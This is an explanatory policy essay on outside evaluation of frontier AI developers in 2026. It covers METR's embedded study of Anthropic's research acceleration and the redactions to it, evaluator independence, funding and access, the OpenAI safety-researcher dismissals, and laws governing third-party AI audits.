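METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published their report on November 5. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use models for free for the work.

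Anthropic provided most of the data that METR asked for. Among the items that thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes from METR's summary are:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- records of how efficiently the company trains and runs its models
- the computing power it uses for training in different areas
- headcount, and which employees contributed to which advances
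- the amount of code that staff produce, and spending on AI agents over time
- internal surveys of how much AI speeds up each team
- documents about research that AI had carried out on its own

METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times. The two organisations had agreed in advance on a wide scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic employees collected data, analysed it and commented on METR's work. METR believes they know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring this kind of acceleration. Such help is valuable, but it meant METR learned much of what it knew from people whose employer it was assessing. According to The Indian Express, METR called its pipeline of information "relatively narrow" and said Anthropic had denied a small number of requests for data.

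METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR said most of those who worked on the project held this view, but that its team disagreed about it.

The main published measurement behind the estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval includes two, the threshold in Anthropic's policy on automated research. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, thought the company had apparently already crossed it.

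The result depends on which models the calculation includes. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put the factor at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because METR also used data from unreleased models. Three of these, which the report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress hadn't sped up, apart from a jump with Mythos. Bot Mutiny reports that the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

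Before the study began, outside statisticians could have settled which models to count, which period to compare with and how to treat other developers, without seeing any confidential data. They could also have asked for a second measure, because the AECI favours tasks whose results are easy to check and may exaggerate progress on other work.

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI. If the company is improving twice as fast as before, the simplest reading is that without AI it would be improving about 1.2 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration, but thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this finding because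 its view of those limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any information that was not already public, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

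The public version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR states that this table and its comments elsewhere in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers can therefore see which conclusions they can partly check. The estimate of research speed has a published measurement and a confidence interval. The finding about limits on progress is much harder to assess because, according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of those limits. Even with a complete table, readers wouldn't know whether the missing evidence supports or weakens a conclusion, and METR could hardly describe some redactions without revealing what it had agreed to remove.

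METR acknowledges that the report does not make the evidence transparent to the public. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. METR therefore warns that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal for questions this serious. thezvi infers that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to make in public. That is possible, but METR describes the evidence as ambiguous, so seeing it might have made some readers less certain.

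Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He added that faster rivals would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

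McCandlish's safety argument is reasonable for a detail such as which training method saved the most computing power, but weaker for the size of the acceleration. ETV Bharat reports that the redactions also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates. Some of those estimates may also have revealed the causes, for instance by showing how much of the acceleration came from data and how much from algorithms. Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public later that month, so commercial sensitivity mattered to the company.

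Neither of McCandlish's reasons rules out showing the evidence to a second evaluator or a regulator that must keep it confidential. A second team could make its own estimate from the same evidence and publish only the result. If that estimate was also about two, readers would depend less on METR's judgement, and rivals would learn almost nothing new. thezvi goes further and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

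Earlier redactions had caused less trouble. METR (2025) found that those in Anthropic's pilot risk report were justified on balance and accurately marked. For a later report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them.

Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic summarised or left out most of this evidence, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. Counting redactions can therefore make a report seem more open than it is, because a company doesn't need to redact evidence it never included.

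### The negotiations over publication

In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters reported that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in private negotiations on October 5, according to two people familiar with the talks. By October 8, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators, and a week later it announced that it would not veto METR's findings.

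Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. This could make it hard for a new evaluator to build a reputation for independence, because readers wouldn't know what its first reports had left out.

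OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract of a type that AI companies already use with evaluators. Such contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

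How broadly a contract defines "confidential" can matter more than whether it gives the company a veto. METR could freely publish its conclusions about research speed, but Anthropic could remove any non-public fact that supported them. Critics can therefore be right that a company controls publication even if the company is also right that it doesn't want to approve the text.

Evaluators may also hold back on their own, and no rule about redactions would reveal wording they softened themselves. During the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They then edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged that worry about deterring developers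 from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter that sets out minimum conditions for outside evaluation: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't specify how independent evaluation should work, so companies and evaluators still have to negotiate the terms.

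### What each remedy lets a reader verify

Several remedies could let outsiders see or publish more without exposing everything. They give readers different kinds of assurance.

| Remedy | What a reader can verify | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Redactions only in listed categories | The stated reason for a gap is on the agreed list | The missing passage fits that reason |
| Right to disclose and dispute redactions | Something is missing, and the evaluator does or doesn't object | The evaluator's description of its importance |
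| Company attestation | Who vouched for a statement, and when | The statement is true |
| Supervised rooms and devices | Nothing directly | The evaluator's account of what it saw |
| Pass mark fixed by a published code | The company did not change the mark after the test | The mark was sensible |
| Sealed or encrypted testing | A particular model got a particular score | The test measures the danger well |

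The acceleration study shows why it matters to list the categories of information that can be redacted. Anthropic's redaction terms for embedded evaluators, which McCandlish describes as a separate arrangement, are narrower than that study's. According to CNA, they cover areas such as customer data and privileged information. If Anthropic can redact little else, it would struggle to justify removing most of the evidence on research speed, but the list offers much less protection if "such as" leaves room for other categories.

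A list of redaction categories works better when somebody checks how the company applies it. Suppose a report has 200 redactions and 30 of them don't fit their labeled category. An independent reader who examined 20 redactions at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 30. That reader would need access to the confidential text but wouldn't have to repeat the whole assessment.

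Evaluators can make a redacted report more informative by describing what is missing. Sato, a METR employee, did this for a report on an OpenAI model. The missing material included details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He wrote that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers still have to trust him on that, but researchers interested in the model's reasoning know to ask for those extracts.

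An attestation is a company's formal statement that something is true, for example that it did not train a model on the questions in a test. It is most useful when it is specific enough for later evidence to contradict. An access log could disprove the statement "No one on the training team could open this file before June 1", while "We take care to avoid contamination" is too vague to disprove that way. An attestation can also be honest but wrong, as Anthropic's first answer about pressure on the chain of thought appears to have been, so the company should have to report what it checked before it signed.

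Supervised rooms and devices help an evaluator see more, but they give readers no direct proof. OpenAI used them in its summer pilot, and Reuters reports that companies have discussed having employees observe embedded teams as they work. Observation protects secrets, but it also shows the company which records the team is examining, and staff may be less frank when a colleague is listening. A locked laptop protects the files with less interference, especially if the evaluator can interview staff in private.

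There is some reason to fear leaks. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents: attackers stole a key for using public models, and attackers later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. Keeping confidential files on the developer's own devices leaves less for such attackers to steal.

Companies have also discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would be a modest restriction for individual researchers, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR could no longer put the same questions to four companies at once, as it did for its Frontier Risk Report. Developers would also compete for the few dozen organisations that do this work.

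Citizen representatives on a panel could also read some test questions or anonymised conversations in a supervised room, without keeping copies. They could question an evaluator with access about material they may not see at all. For example, they might ask whether anything in the redacted evidence should make them choose a stricter limit, and the evaluator could answer yes or no without revealing the evidence. The panel would still depend on the evaluator, though it would decide which question the evaluator answered.

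### Testing a model without revealing it

Some technical methods reduce the need to trust either side. The simplest lets a company prove that it set a pass mark before the test without publishing the mark. The company uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. In practice, nobody can work back from the code to the text or find another text with the same code. The procedure has four steps:

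1. The company writes down the pass mark and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the code for this text before the test.
3. After the test, it shows the mark and the random number to an auditor or the public.
4. Anyone who has them can repeat the calculation and check that the code matches.

Without the random number, anyone could calculate the codes for every mark from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched. The method takes almost no effort, and OpenAI could have used it for the thresholds it said it had preregistered for gpt-oss-120b. METR would then have had proof of when OpenAI set the thresholds, even if METR saw them only after the experiments.

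Running the test itself in secret is harder. One method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed to keep even the computer's owner from reading what is inside. The developer loads its encrypted model and the evaluator loads encrypted questions. A program both sides have agreed on runs the test and releases only the score and a signed record of which program ran, so neither side has to give its secret to the other. Both still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken into such environments before.

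Cryptographic proofs can remove some of the need to trust the developer. The developer publishes a code that identifies its model, runs the test and produces a proof that the identified model gave those answers. Others can check this proof, called a zero-knowledge proof, without seeing the model. The method doesn't by itself hide the questions from the developer. The developer and an outside tester can hide the model and the questions from each other by computing on encrypted data, but that takes even more work.

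Creating such a proof takes far more computing than running the model. If it took 1,000 times as much, a proof for a 300-question quiz would take as much computing as 300,000 ordinary answers, which a large developer could probably manage. A proof for a two-hour agent task would take 2,000 hours on the same machine, or about 83 days. At that rate, proofs would be practical for short quizzes long before they were practical for tests of agents.

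If a sealed test releases only the score, the evaluator can't tell whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because it refused to answer. Nobody can check whether the automatic grader accepts designs that wouldn't work, which was one of Anthropic's doubts about its DNA-screening test. The developer can't object to faulty questions because it never sees them. The two sides could agree to release a small random sample of answers to a specialist they both trust, though each answer would reveal a little about the model or the questions.

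For the study of research speed, a sealed test could have confirmed the benchmark scores of Anthropic's unreleased models without giving outsiders access to the models. This would have given readers independent support for part of the 1.9 estimate. It could not have replaced the interviews or settled how to interpret evidence that METR's own staff disagreed about.

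## Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the outsiders

After Anthropic removed most of METR's evidence on research speed, the public had to rely on METR's judgement. How much weight that judgement deserves depends partly on what METR would lose by displeasing Anthropic. A developer can put pressure on evaluators by choosing who gets the work, paying for it, controlling access to its models or affecting people's careers. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for access.

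### Choosing the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers, which worries experts cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A company can benefit from this choice without anyone acting dishonestly. Suppose three of ten qualified evaluators would call a borderline model acceptable. The model would have a 30% chance of passing if the evaluator were chosen at random, but a company that has read the evaluators' earlier reports can hire one of the lenient three.

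A company that chooses its evaluators also decides much of the evaluations' design. If it hires SecureBio and Apollo but no psychiatrist, it has in effect decided that no outsider will examine how its chatbot treats users in distress.

The field is small, and the same few names recur. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR lists the model evaluations it has published since 2023 and marks nearly all as partnerships with the developer. The exceptions are three 2025 reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR could download and test without asking anyone, unlike the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

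### METR's free credits and Accenture's fee

METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, but it accepts access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products. It has disclosed that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports. Donors fund METR, which announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). METR could probably use donations to buy computing power elsewhere if a developer stopped providing credits, but it could not use them to buy access to an unreleased model.

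David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That answers only part of the criticism, since someone can invest in Anthropic without being an executive there.

By contrast, Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly when it named the consulting company its first embedded evaluator on September 18, 2026. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Anthropic argues that Accenture will bring useful knowledge of how businesses use AI, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*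 notes that the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. That group promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation work mentioned the potential conflict.

Accenture's joint business with Anthropic is probably a bigger problem than the fee. Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it could survive losing Anthropic as a client far more easily than a small evaluator could. But if Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, it would damage a product that Accenture, its parent company, helps to sell. A separate team and a rule against discussing findings with the sales staff would reduce the pressure, though both teams would still have the same owner.

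Anthropic says it is paying Accenture because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. In October, when METR's staff began working inside the company, Anthropic set out requirements for embedded evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, these include owning no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture would struggle to meet the financial requirement because Anthropic is paying it. On a strict reading, METR might fail the operational requirement because its staff use Anthropic's laptops and tools.

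SecureBio says in its published principles that it asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no funding for other assessments. It says it discloses which arrangement applies in every public report.

### What the evaluators' letter would allow

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 researchers signed the public letter on outside evaluation described earlier. The signatories also asked that AI companies neither own nor govern evaluators, and that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies and accept no payment or reward that depends on what they find.

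The letter doesn't forbid all payment. Accenture could take Anthropic's fee as long as the amount didn't depend on the findings, but the joint business group looks like the kind of tie the letter rules out. METR could accept free credits unless Anthropic made them conditional on a favourable report.

Few companies would write such a condition into a contract, and they don't need to, because an evaluator that hopes for more work already has a reason to avoid offending its client. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" A multi-year contract that the company can't cancel over a bad report would protect an evaluator better than a ban on bonuses for good reports.

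### How dependence on access shaped a report

METR has described in unusual detail how wanting to stay on good terms with developers affected its Frontier Risk Report on four companies. It says its work relies on strong relationships with them, and that this is partly why it let any participant leave the pilot silently. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and companies removed some details that supported the report's main claims.

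METR left out some unflattering claims because it couldn't solidly defend them and they mattered little to the assessment. Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but a reviewer who demands stronger proof for criticism than for praise will produce a report that is too favorable, even if every sentence in it is true. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that the pilot wasn't designed to hold companies robustly to account.

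If companies can leave an assessment unannounced after seeing their private results, the public report can understate how common poor practice is. Suppose eight companies join, four with good monitoring of their AI agents and four with poor monitoring. Two of those with poor monitoring see their results and leave. The public report then shows poor monitoring at two of six companies, or a third, when the true share was half. If the evaluator published how many companies had joined, without naming them, readers would at least know that two had left.

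METR had a practical reason to offer the option. The process had no established template, and some companies might have refused to try it if withdrawing meant public embarrassment. A report on four willing companies is more useful than no report. One reader fairly commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

Good terms in one project don't carry over to the next. No company had a veto over the Frontier Risk Report, but in September 2026, according to Tom's Guide, METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text. The following month, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's embedded work.

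Public bodies can lose access too. ITPro reports that Anthropic has withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had helped test earlier Anthropic models before release. Companies give outside evaluators pre-release access voluntarily, as Apollo Research (2026) notes. METR once said that whether it did more of this work would depend partly on whether companies were willing to work with it and whether governments would require access. It added in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had never meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

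### Careers

Evaluators and developers' employees often know one another. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from some AI companies, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with employees of such companies. Under its conflict of interest policy, METR weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs.

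People also move between developers and outside evaluators. Miles Brundage, who runs the auditing organisation AVERI, previously led policy research at OpenAI, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Former employees know which records a company keeps and where its tests tend to go wrong, which helps them design better tests. The prospect of moving the other way is more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a personal reason not to embarrass it. Evaluators could promise not to join a company for a year or two after assessing it, but in a field of a few dozen organisations this might drive away some of the best candidates.

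An evaluator also depends on the company's employees to explain its records and mention problems nobody has asked about. A contract that guarantees access won't make them talk if they fear for their jobs.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety employees Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Balesni and Korbak both linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

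Korbak, the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

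Balesni's account is similar. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed this access for work and had been unable to get the IT staff to remove it.

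OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three fired researchers had described. OpenAI told NPR that each of them had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

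The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI hasn't published what the three researchers did. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi is very critical of the company but acknowledges that it may have legal and ethical reasons for withholding this. Both accounts could also be partly true, because an employee whose job is to explain confidential systems to outsiders could break a confidentiality rule while doing it.

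Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An employee who can't tell which remark led to a colleague's dismissal has good reason to say as little as possible.

In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Korbak had feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. However, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo limits which employees the assessors can talk to freely.

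Written rules would protect both sides. OpenAI could list the kinds of records that a technical contact may share without asking, name the person who approves everything else, and log each approval. If the company later accused a contact of sharing too much, the contact could point to the log.

### Meta's election studies

Social media offers the best precedent for outsiders and a company jointly designing research on the company's own data. In 2020, Facebook (now Meta) began studies of how Facebook and Instagram affected people during that year's US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose the other outside researchers.

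The academics and Meta's staff worked out the questions and methods together, and recorded their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. Meta covered the cost of collecting data but didn't pay the academics. It could check papers for privacy and legal problems, while the lead academics had the final say over what the papers concluded. Formally, these terms are better than most AI evaluators get, but Meta kept the raw data, and only its staff could use it directly.

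In one of the experiments, volunteers spent three months with a feed that showed posts in chronological order instead of ranking them with Meta's algorithm. They saw more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers found no significant change in how polarised their political attitudes were.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison followed the project as an independent observer. In *Science* in 2023, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but didn't recommend the project as a model for others. He wrote that the academics had "independence by permission". They depended on Meta's staff to explain how the data were organised, so they could easily miss a useful question because they didn't know Meta had the records to answer it.

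When the first papers came out in July 2023, Meta presented them as evidence that its platforms do little to polarise people. Some of the academics thought this overstated the results. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued, also in *Science*, that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the algorithm in the experiment was not the one people normally used.

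Suppose, using invented figures, that 4% of the posts in a feed ordered by time come from untrustworthy sources, and that the algorithm's usual figure is also 4%. Emergency measures then lower the algorithm's figure to 3%. An experiment run while the measures applied would correctly find that the algorithm shows people less untrustworthy material than the time-ordered feed does, but in a normal month there would be no difference. Meta had spoken publicly about temporary measures at the time, so the change wasn't simply hidden. The comparison still holds for the weeks when the measures applied, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the year.

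Outsiders who help design a test of an AI system might agree with the developer to compare a new safety filter with the old one. The developer's engineers might then adjust the old filter halfway through the test for unrelated reasons. An agreement on joint design should therefore require the developer to log every change to either filter during the test and show the outsiders the log before they interpret the result.

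### What the rules require

Most laws and voluntary agreements on AI safety contain little about who designs a developer's internal tests. The table gives their status in late 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it provides | Part for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | In use since 2025; signing is voluntary | Independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time | Their own testing, but no say in the company's internal tests |
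| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish their safety frameworks and say how far they used outside evaluators | Neither design nor audit |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | A state framework for independent verification organisations | Checking against safety criteria |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | A state registry of AI auditors | None in design; supports audits |
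| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Large developers commission outside compliance audits and publish summaries | Audit afterwards |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Companies work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Assessment on terms the companies negotiate |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress in July 2026 | Licensed outside organisations assess safety frameworks | Assessment that could criticise a design |

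The EU Code comes closest to giving outsiders a role in the testing itself. Companies that sign it agree, with some exceptions, to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their most powerful models. Those evaluators can write their own tests, but the developer chooses the evaluators and doesn't have to change its own tests, even if an outsider would have designed them differently.

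SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A developer could report that no outsider had taken part and still comply. The law also protects certain safety employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. It doesn't name outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, so that protection would probably have been little help to somebody in Korbak's position.

Illinois goes further by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance from January 1, 2028, according to MINT Lab. Because the developer commissions the audit, it also chooses the auditor. If a company's safety framework called for a staff survey like the one METR criticised, an auditor could truthfully certify that the company had carried it out.

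California's two new laws and the FRONTIER Act all build on independent verification. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed in 2025 that the government license verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps in the same direction. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the California bills, though OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement.

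Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom helped draft. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), outside experts would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks "within acceptable bounds". They could object to a threshold or a missing test that a compliance auditor might have to accept. Citizen representatives could help set the bounds that these experts apply.

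The White House accord is one page long and legally unenforceable. OpenAI's four November agreements differ widely in scope and access, and the accord gives no basis for judging which of them comply.

### Paying through a common fund

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common assessment fund. The fund would pay evaluators, so no single company could punish an unfavourable report by withholding a fee. The proposal cites Enron, the energy company whose collapse in 2001 destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and another $27 million from other services. Accenture, like Andersen, has other business with the company it is supposed to check.

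A fund can still depend on its biggest contributors. Under a levy of 0.1% of revenue, a developer that earns $50 billion a year would pay $50 million, while one just above Illinois' threshold would pay about $500,000. If two very large companies provided most of the money, the fund's managers would have reason to worry about losing either one. A legal duty to contribute would solve this problem, which a voluntary fund couldn't avoid.

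Pooled funding would also leave evaluators dependent on developers for access. METR takes no fees from developers, but its account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that it still adjusted its work to keep them willing to cooperate. A fund would most help evaluators that now need developers' fees to cover their costs, and work on subjects that donors neglect.

### Letting a public body assign evaluators

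A public body could instead choose the evaluator from a list of qualified organisations. In the earlier example, a borderline model would then have only a 30% chance of getting one of the three lenient evaluators. The evaluator would also have less reason to please the company, because the company couldn't offer it the next job.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that evaluators who rely on developers for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff" unless the government oversees them. Licensing alone wouldn't be enough, because a company that may choose among ten licensed organisations can still look for the most lenient one. The government would also have to assign the work, or check the organisations' results closely enough to remove the lenient ones.

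Researchers have been asking for something similar on a smaller scale for years. In a 2024 open letter, they proposed that independent reviewers decide which researchers get access to companies' systems, partly so that companies couldn't select their own evaluators (DailyAI, *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations*). *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* compares four kinds of test developer: the government itself, contractors working with it, outside groups with grants, and AI companies. It proposes nine criteria for choosing who should develop a test, along with accreditation and a broker to match outside evaluators with companies.

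The main objection is that the public body may not be competent or independent either. It would need staff who can tell a good biology evaluator from a poor one, and such people are already scarce. A government may also want a domestic company to release its model quickly, or plan to buy the model for its own use. The body could leave officials less room to favour anyone by publishing its selection criteria and drawing at random from the organisations that meet them.

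Citizens' panels avoid part of this problem, since members do not need rare expertise and organisers can draw them by lot. But somebody still appoints the organisers and the expert witnesses. A company also has less reason to interfere with a panel's membership if it is free to ignore the panel.

### A legal right of access

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. With a legal right to see certain records, METR could contest a redaction or publish an unflattering finding without risking its next assessment.

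The European Union already gives researchers a right like this for social media. Under its Digital Services Act, once a national regulator approves the researchers and their proposed study of a very large platform, the platform must give them the data. The platform can ask for changes to protect trade secrets, but the regulator decides. If Stroud and Tucker had held such a right in 2020, they could have requested some of the data without first agreeing on the project with Meta.

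A weaker protection would be a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who test a product in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes a version in which companies promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts or take legal action against them. This helps people who test released products, but it wouldn't give them access to training records or drafts of internal tests.

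Companies' strongest objection to a right of access is the risk of leaks. Opening that right to anyone who claims to be an evaluator would be reckless, so laws would have to require vetting and secure equipment. In 2026, Louise Marie Hurel, Elijah Glantz and Daniel Cuthbert published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, itself a developer of frontier AI, supported the project.

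A company can also obey such a law while helping as little as possible. It can hand over a million files with no guide to them, or send a lawyer to every interview. Employees who fear dismissal may answer only the questions they are asked. The law could require a knowledgeable contact and protect staff who speak to authorised evaluators, but it would be hard to force anyone to volunteer information that an outsider hasn't thought to ask for.

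Most rights of access also cover only existing records. To give outsiders a part in the design, a law would have to entitle them to see the test plan before the first run, propose changes and receive a written answer. None of the rules in the table clearly does this.
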